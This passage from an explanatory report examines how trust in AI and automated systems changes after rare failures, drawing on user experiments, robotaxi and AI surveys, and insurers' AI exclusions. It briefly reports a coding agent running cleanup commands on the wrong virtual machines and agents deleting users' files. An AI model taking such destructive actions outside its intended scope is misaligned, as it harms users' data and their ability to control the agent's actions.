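The informed and uninformed groups revised their estimates in much the same way, although the uninformed group should have followed the assistant less if people avoided advice of unknown quality. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the informed group thought the assistant had been right 68% of the time, and the uninformed group thought 67%. The uninformed participants had apparently assumed a plausible accuracy, and many of the informed participants had either forgotten the figure of 76% or not believed it.

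Both groups used the advice too little. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 66% when they saw it, but they would have reached 76% by always agreeing with the assistant. How much they changed their estimates depended on how sure they had been. When the assistant disagreed, those who had been almost certain that a person was under 21 raised their estimate of the chance that the person was 21 or older from 2.5% to 32% on average. Those who had leaned only slightly towards "under 21" changed theirs by about 8 points. Given the assistant's accuracy, this second group should have changed their estimates by about 24 points if its mistakes were unrelated to their own.

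This is only weak evidence against ambiguity aversion, because Kovach and colleagues did not let participants choose between an assistant of known accuracy and one of unknown accuracy, the closest equivalent of Ellsberg's urns. Insurers do face a similar choice, since they can turn down a risk they cannot estimate. The assistant was also wrong about a quarter of the time, so the experiment shows little about how people respond to an unknown rate of rare failures.

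### How much one failure matters

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and to judge it more harshly than a human adviser. In their forecasting experiments, people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Other researchers have found cases in which people prefer algorithms to human judgment.

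*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes also put people off generative AI. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the ten attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bids measure reliance because participants who bid too little did not get to use the tool.

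| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents between the top and bottom rows, while the expected reward fell by 20. Participants undervalued the most reliable tool by the largest amount. They may have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write the instructions, which they had to do themselves for the new diagrams. The experiment also had no group that saw ten successes, so it could not measure the effect of a first failure, which matters most for a system that seldom fails.

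*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how one or more unusual mistakes affected trust. People bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The AI was right about 70% of the time and displayed a confidence score that was usually lower when it was wrong. After ten questions, the researchers inserted wrong answers with high confidence scores. One such answer lowered later bets by an estimated 0.5 cents, which could have been due to chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, and both drops were statistically significant.

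These participants expected errors because the AI had been wrong on almost a third of the ordinary questions. A single mistake by a system that has never failed before could have a much larger effect.

Trust depends on how serious an AI's mistakes are as well as how many it makes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, and the researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it occurred. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

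Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI classified 13 images correctly and then made a severe mistake on the last one. When that mistake was mild, trust was 3.35. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military scenario, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media scenario, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant, but with 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a real effect there.

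Freel and colleagues measured only stated trust. Participants never had to decide whether to act on the AI's next classification, and someone who rates a system 2.72 out of 5 might still use it if the alternative is to check every image by hand.

The kind of failure may also affect trust. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

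| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the bottle | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.7 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.2 |

The evidence for a difference between these failures was weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the sample, trust fell less when the robot threw away someone's thermos than when it failed to pick up a bottle, even though throwing away the thermos does more damage. Participants were betting on whether the robot could do the task next time, so a smooth movement with the wrong object may have reassured them about its ability. Of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% said that it had completed the task.

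File deletion by coding agents often resembles the thermos more than the failed grasp. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran its cleanup on the wrong virtual machines, it executed the commands competently. If the robot result holds for software, users may not notice such a failure, or may lose less confidence after it than after a harmless crash.

### How trust recovers

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how trust recovers. In its driving-simulator experiment, 40 people watched YouTube videos while the car drove itself on a motorway. They remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. On the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Participants rated their trust eight times during each drive, on a scale from 1 to 7, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how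 much they watched the road.

After a swerve, trust fell by 31% in the group that experienced the failures early in the drive and by 35% in the group that experienced them late, a difference that was not significant. The researchers followed recovery in the early group, which had 20 people. Trust had started to rise ten seconds after the second swerve, and it kept rising as the car drove normally. Participants also watched the road more after the failure and then went back to their videos. By the end of the drive, they were monitoring the car about as much as at the beginning.

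Stated trust and reliance therefore changed in the same direction, but trust took longer than monitoring to return to its earlier level. A manufacturer that looked only at drivers' behaviour might conclude that the failure no longer mattered, even though drivers still felt uneasy. If it looked only at a survey from the same time, it might conclude that drivers were being more careful than they were.

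Ebinger and colleagues found no effect of timing, which seems to conflict with Freel and colleagues' finding that a severe mistake did the most harm at the end. The difference probably arises because the two studies measured trust at different times. Ebinger and colleagues compared trust just before and just after each failure. Freel and colleagues measured it only once, after the last image. By then, participants who had seen an early mistake had also seen up to 13 correct classifications. A late failure may do no more damage than an early one but leave less time for trust to recover.

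Trust in the robot arm also recovered quickly. Participants who saw a failure and then two successful videos had an average score of 3.9, compared with 4.6 for those whose first video included a success. Across all groups, 95% of participants by then bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, Violette and colleagues found no sign that the failure harmed trust.

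In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, by contrast, trust hardly recovered. Participants who had seen five confidently wrong answers bet 5.4 cents on average up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. Those who had seen none bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. One possible reason is that the wrong answers made participants stop trusting the confidence score, which they had been using to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who no longer believes an AI's confidence score has no easy way to check whether it has become reliable again, whereas a driver can see that a car has stopped swerving.

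The experiment required all these participants to keep watching the system after it failed, but real users can leave. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove and never goes near one again, even when it is cold. Because the cat stays away, it never has the experiences that would correct its fear. Similarly, a user who uninstalls the agent after losing a folder will not see the next 10,000 sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

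People who cannot avoid the activity seem to recover from severe events, though slowly. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who had been in a serious collision. The drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months. They then began to take more risks again, though still fewer than before the crash. This recovery was far slower than the one in the simulator, where nobody was at risk.

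### Telling users about limitations

If users misjudge a system because they lack information, giving them more should help. A warning that just makes people use the system less is not enough, because although it may reduce over-reliance, it will also lead them to reject correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives ten wrong answers in 10,000, and a warning makes users reject 5% of all answers at random. They will reject about 500 correct answers and, on average, 0.5 of the ten wrong ones.

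*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people who used AI to complete tasks such as finding a product or choosing a diagnosis. It distinguishes reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) and verification (checking it). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so researchers often had to infer from people's final decisions whether a warning had made them more doubtful.

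General warnings did little to reduce reliance on AI. In one study, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were about as likely to follow its diagnostic advice as students who did not see it. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which this helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citing sources can also help, because it makes an answer easier to check. But explanations can do harm. In one study, they increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

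Specific information should have the greatest advantage over a general warning when failures are rare. A general warning gives users no reason to check one answer more carefully than another, and few people will check thousands of answers to find one mistake. Suppose, as before, that a coding agent has full access without a sandbox in one session in a hundred, and that all deletions happen in those sessions. Users who know this can prevent every deletion by taking precautions in 1% of their sessions. This is why OpenAI's statement that deletions occurred "most commonly" in that setting was useful to them, even though it gave no rate. A few cases may be enough to identify a dangerous setting long before there are enough to estimate the failure rate.

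Knowing only how often a system is right seems to be less useful. In the experiment with photographs, people who knew the assistant's accuracy did not make better final judgments than people who didn't. The accuracy figure covered all the photographs, so it could not show them which advice to doubt.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more specific disclosure with 418 adults in the United Kingdom. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to systems that show some of the basis for their output. Participants rated an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. Beforehand, one group was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both, and one group saw no examples.

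The disclosure had no significant effect on overall trust in the system after the researchers controlled for existing differences between participants, such as their general willingness to trust AI. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, compared with the group that saw no examples. The researchers found no evidence that people became better at judging the AI over the 15 images.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of images explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' ratings of predictions and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained a further 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so even participants who gave every prediction the same rating would have come closer to its actual performance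 on some sets. The set of images explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained 5.4%. The experiment also measured only stated trust, and participants never had to act on a prediction.

The timing of a disclosure may matter as much as its content. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning influences people more when it comes before their first decision than when it follows a run of safe experiences. A developer that learns of a rare failure months after release is warning people who have mostly had safe experiences, so the warning may influence them less.

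### From frequent failures to rare ones

The failures in these experiments had only minor consequences for participants and were far more common than the failures that are hard to measure in real use.

| Experiment | Failures participants saw | Most they could lose or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | 2 in a 15-minute drive | nothing |
| Freel and colleagues | at most 1 in 14 images | nothing |
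| Ventura and colleagues | at least 2 in 15 predictions | a £1.50 bonus |
| Violette and colleagues | at most 1 in 3 videos | $2 per bet |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 in 10 diagrams | 50 cents per task |
| Kovach and colleagues | about 38 in 160 photographs | a $6 bonus |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | about 3 in 10 answers, plus up to 9 planted errors | 10 cents per bet |

The simulated car failed about once every ten miles. Waymo's cars have had an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles.

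Researchers use frequent failures because studying rare ones would take too many participants. If an AI fails once in 10,000 tasks and each participant completes 100, only about 1% of participants will see a failure, so a study would need about 10,000 participants for 100 of them to see one. Researchers therefore insert failures deliberately, which guarantees that participants see one but leaves out the long run of successes that would normally come first.

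A long clean record could considerably change how a failure affects trust. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a failure rate as (failures + 1)/(uses + 2). Hertwig and Wulff use it to illustrate what people near Vesuvius might conclude from quiet years. After 13 correct images, the estimate is 1/15, or 6.7%, and a mistake on the next image raises it to 2/16, or 12.5%. After 1,000 clean sessions with a coding agent, the estimate is about 0.1%, and a deletion in the next session raises it to about 0.2%. The estimated failure rate roughly doubles in both cases, but the expected success rate falls from 93% to 88% after the image mistake and only from 99.9% to 99.8% after the deletion.

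Few people would change their rating on a 1-to-7 trust scale if an agent's estimated reliability fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, but that drop could be a good reason to change how they use the agent. In the earlier example about supervision, watching the agent is worthwhile if it deletes files more often than once in 960 sessions. The failure raises the estimated rate from one in 1,002, just below that threshold, to about one in 500, so the user should start watching. A study that measured only stated trust might find almost no effect of a failure that ought to change people's behaviour.

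Real users may not reason this way, and the experiments don't show whether a long clean record would reduce the loss of trust after a failure or make the failure more shocking. People may also reach conclusions too soon. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident.

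Severity is even harder to study, because researchers cannot ethically injure participants or delete their files. Freel and colleagues found that imagined severity lowered trust, and actually losing years of work would probably lower it more. The experiments also leave out how a company behaves after a failure, which mattered in the Cruise case.

Developers could use their own logs to study how much users rely on an agent after a rare, severe failure. They could compare users whose files the agent had deleted with similar users who had lost nothing, measuring how often each group then gave the agent full access or approved its commands without reading them. They would have to count the users who stopped using the agent altogether, since leaving them out would make reliance appear to recover faster and more completely than it did.

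## What surveys and insurers reveal about distrust

Outsiders know more about how often driverless taxis fail than about how often almost any other AI system does, yet most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in one. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7% said "extremely" or "very" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

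Developers publish much less about the rare failures of chatbots and other AI tools, but people use these tools widely. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of people across 47 countries used AI regularly. If missing data on failures were the main cause of distrust, people would be warier of chatbots than of robotaxis. The comparison is rough, because a car can kill its passengers, while a chatbot's mistakes usually do less harm.

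### Trust while the safety data grew

AAA, the American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said yes, according to Fortune (2017). Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a lower 2017 figure of 63%, rising to over 70% by 2019. The share was 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. In January 2025, 61% of the more than 1,000 drivers AAA interviewed said they would be afraid, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

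In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving cars fell by 17 points between early 2017 and 2025 but rose by 6 points between 2022 and 2025, so the trend depends on the starting year. With about 1,000 drivers in each survey, a change of 4 points could easily be chance, and the latest drop is only slightly larger than that. Waymo drove most of its driverless miles after 2022, so fear was higher in 2025 than it had been before most of the evidence for Waymo's safety existed. Cruise's crash in October 2023 probably doesn't explain the 13-point jump in that year's survey, because the survey came before the crash if AAA ran it early in the year, as it did in 2025.

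The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey of about 2,000 people a year. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analyses the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about automation. Their trust in fully self-driving cars to avoid a crash fell significantly over the period, as did their comfort with robotaxis. Among 316 drivers who answered both near the start and near the end, the share who would most like to own a fully self-driving car fell from 34% to about 25%, but the full sample showed no significant trend in that preference.

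Trust rose for cars that steer and control their speed but need a driver's constant supervision. Most newer cars have these features, so drivers may have come to trust them through use. The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns made people warier of full automation, but it did not test this.

Trust in AI in general also fell. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems dropped from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. The researchers think that people learned more about AI's limitations as they used it, which may be right, although people who used AI more also tended to trust it more. In the United States, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, according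 to a Pew survey of 3,488 people reported by SSRS.

### What the answers measure

Estimates of how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car differ, partly because of wording. Pew Research Center (2026) asked, "Do you ever ride in a driverless car?", and 5% said yes. Someone who had taken a single ride on holiday might have answered no. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 7% of 8,567 adults had ridden in one as of February and March 2026.

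Cox Automotive, which provides services and software to the car industry, found a much higher share of riders, 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Robotaxis reached more cities during 2026, but that probably didn't more than double the number of riders. Some respondents may have counted cars with driver assistance, or the sample may have included too many people interested in cars. Either problem would make Cox's other results about riders less reliable.

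Answers about willingness depend just as much on wording. About 23% of Pew's respondents and 25% of Batur and Pendyala's said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car, while Cox found that 55% were "open to" using robotaxis. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 Americans which they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, and 78% chose a taxi with a human driver. These answers are compatible, because a person can be open to trying a robotaxi, feel uneasy about it and still prefer a human driver.

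Gillespie and colleagues describe 54% of people as wary of trusting AI, but this figure combines 35% who were unwilling to trust it with 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. Despite this wariness, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

A well-sampled survey can show how many people say they distrust a system and whether that number is changing. To show that a missing failure rate causes distrust, researchers would need to run an experiment within the survey. For example, they could show the crash record to a random half of the respondents before asking everyone how comfortable they would be with the system.

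### The reasons people give

Malfunction is the most common concern about self-driving cars in the AAA Foundation's survey. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were extremely or very concerned that a car able to drive itself anywhere might malfunction, compared with 71.7% for cost, 68.1% for hacking and 61.4% for data privacy. The question did not cover how often drivers expected a malfunction, so some may fear a rare disaster while others may believe that the cars malfunction often.

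Failure is a less prominent concern for AI in general. Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 risks, and system failure tied for eighth, with 79% of people at least moderately concerned.

| Risk | At least moderately concerned | Had experienced or observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human contact | 83% | 55% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
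| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
| System failure | 79% | 46% |
| Inaccurate results | 77% | 54% |

The ranking is not very informative, because people who worry about one risk on a list often worry about most of them. The last column is more useful because it shows that nearly half of the respondents reported experiencing or observing a system failure, so many of them were probably thinking of ordinary failures rather than rare ones.

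Economic worries are at least as widespread. KPBS (2026) reports a University of California San Diego study in which 85% of 4,631 US adults expected driverless cars to cost jobs, and about 46% expected them to widen the income gap. A better crash record would not ease these concerns, and might increase them by speeding up the adoption of driverless cars. The study came out in March 2026, but HealthDay (2026) notes that the survey dates from late 2021, before most Americans could have used a robotaxi.

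Loss of control is another reason for distrust. In the Cox survey, 61% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi were uncomfortable without a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). In the same group, 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, which fits better with a lack of information about safety. Waymo's record on serious crashes would probably meet that standard, so some of these people may not know about it or may not believe it.

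Some people might accept a regulator's approval instead of a failure rate. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, April 2026) reports a poll in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety campaigns for such requirements, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

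Gillespie and colleagues also found a strong correlation, 0.67, between trusting AI and thinking that its regulation is adequate. This does not show that regulation creates trust. One of the four statements used to measure adequacy was that there were enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI, and agreeing with that is close to saying that one trusts AI. Also, 83% of respondents did not know of any AI laws in their country, so they could not have been judging specific laws.

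### People who have taken a ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, who also counted people who were somewhat comfortable, found that 72% of riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

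These gaps could exist even if riding never changed anyone's mind. In Pew's figures, comfortable riders make up 2% of all adults and comfortable non-riders about 4.7%. If all riders felt the same way before their first ride, about 30% of comfortable adults have taken one, compared with about 3% of the rest. That is plausible, since people who like the idea are more likely to try it. Riders are also younger and better educated than average, and both groups tend to be more comfortable with driverless cars.

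In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said their opinion had improved after a ride, which is more direct evidence of a change. The figure depends on people remembering what they used to think, and on Cox having correctly identified the riders. Even so, riding probably does reassure people.

Passengers learn whether the car brakes smoothly and stops at lights, and may conclude that it is also safe in unusual situations. They can't learn from their rides how rare serious crashes are. By the rule of three, 50 rides without a crash rule out only rates above 6 in 100 rides. Their conclusion might be correct for Waymo, but they would be equally reassured by a car that drove just as smoothly and had ten times as many fatal crashes.

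About three in four people wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were just as likely to want this as people who had never ridden.

### Pricing an unknown failure rate

A survey respondent can answer "somewhat comfortable" with AI, but an insurer has to set a price or refuse coverage. To set a price, the insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average cost. A company with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 million claim has an expected loss of $1,000 a year.

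Suppose an insurer has sold AI policies that each pay at most $1 million, and has seen no claims in 10,000 policy-years (a policy-year is one policy in force for one year). By the rule of three, the claim rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 policy-years. If each claim costs the full $1 million, the expected loss per policy could be as high as $300 a year, or only $1 if the real rate is one in a million.

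An insurer that starts with the flat prior used by Littlewood and Strigini would estimate an average claim rate of 1 in 10,000 and an expected loss of $100 per policy. To be able to pay claims if the rate is actually 3 in 10,000, it would need another $200 per policy in reserve. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the insurer has to charge $20 more, which brings the price to $120 before expenses and profit. The $20 is a charge for uncertainty, but it covers the real cost of holding the reserve and doesn't come from ambiguity aversion.

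Selling more policies does not remove this cost. Let *L* be the limit, *N* the number of policies sold for the coming year, *m* the average of the possible claim rates and *v* their variance, which measures how widely they are spread. If claims are independent once the rate is fixed, the variance of the average loss per policy is approximately

*L*² × *m*/*N* + *L*² × *v*

The left-hand term comes from luck in the number of claims, and the right-hand term from not knowing the rate. In this example, with 10,000 policies, each term contributes a standard deviation of $100. With a million policies, luck contributes only $10, but the unknown rate still contributes $100. An insurer can narrow the range of possible rates only by learning more about the true rate.

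A client may know more about its own risk than the insurer does, which can lead to what economists call adverse selection. At a price of $120, a client whose claim rate is 1 in a million has little reason to buy cover worth $1 in expected claims, while a client whose rate is 1 in 1,000 gets cover worth $1,000. If the safer clients leave and the riskier ones stay, claims will exceed the insurer's estimate, and raising the price will drive away more of the safer clients.

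### AI exclusions in US liability policies

Many business insurance policies have not mentioned AI, so they could cover AI-related losses by default. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, describes how insurers are changing this. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026.

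Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) prints descriptions of three AI exclusions from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. A narrower version removes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

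Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have filed to use AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show that its policies contain one. AIG, for example, filed but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

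The wording of the ISO exclusions is well documented, but some of the most striking claims about the market come from the press. CSIS cites The Information for its figure that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, citing people familiar with the policy. Nobody seems to know how many businesses have already lost cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

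Technology errors and omissions insurance, which pays for mistakes in technology products and services, is more likely than general liability to cover a deleted database. Fenwick says claims over a software failure may fall under it, but some insurers are narrowing this cover too. A business without insurance may not recover much from the developer either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual-property claims. A firm that paid $20,000 in that period and lost data worth $1 million could therefore recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI.

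Insurers sell specialist AI cover, but in small amounts. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per client. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures the tool's performance.

### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurers are wary of covering AI partly because they lack a history of losses. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often do not know whether a client uses AI, so they lack figures for how much AI use they insure as well as for losses. Munich Re's mortgage product suggests that an insurer will offer cover when it can examine the AI system.

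It is less clear how much of the problem comes from the unknown claim rate. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS's summary lists loss frequency as one of the three, but its detailed discussion lists average loss size instead. Loss size would be a serious obstacle even if insurers knew the frequency. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If insurers knew that a loss occurred once in 10,000 policy-years, the expected annual loss without a coverage limit would still range from about 8 Canadian cents to $150,000.

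Insurers also worry that one faulty model could harm many clients at once. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a $1 million policy and a one-in-1,000 chance of a claim in any year, and the insurer knows this rate exactly. It will pay an average of $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, ten or more will occur in the same year only about once in 9 million years, so $10 million in reserve would almost always be enough. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once in 1,000 years. The average loss is the same, but even $900 million in reserve would not cover the claims in a year when the model fails.

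A longer loss history would not solve this problem, and it would take much longer to collect, because a year without claims from 1,000 clients who use the same model is only one test of whether that model fails for all of them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The US government agreed to share catastrophic terrorism losses with insurers after the September 11, 2001 attacks for a similar reason.

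Unsettled law probably explains some of the exclusions better than rare failures do. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. CSIS describes this as a cumulative total, which can only go up, and Carrier Management notes the data come from Testudo, a company that underwrites AI risks. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and these concern how companies build and use AI, not how often it malfunctions. ISO's narrower exclusion leaves bodily injury and property damage covered, which also suggests some insurers worry mainly about what AI writes.

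The exclusions may also be an ordinary step towards selling AI cover separately, as happened with cyber insurance. Insurers first covered cyberattacks by default under general policies, then excluded them and sold separate policies. CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", so an exclusion can help a client keep the rest of its cover. On this view, the exclusions are weak evidence of whether insurers think AI is dangerous. But cyber insurers also began with little loss history, so a lack of data may be one reason insurers separate the risk.

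The next few years should help distinguish these explanations. If missing data are the main obstacle, insurers should offer better terms to clients who share their logs, and raise limits as the record grows. If shared failures are the main obstacle, limits will probably stay low even for systems with a long record, unless governments cover the largest losses. If unclear liability law is the problem, insurers should narrow their exclusions as court rulings clarify it.
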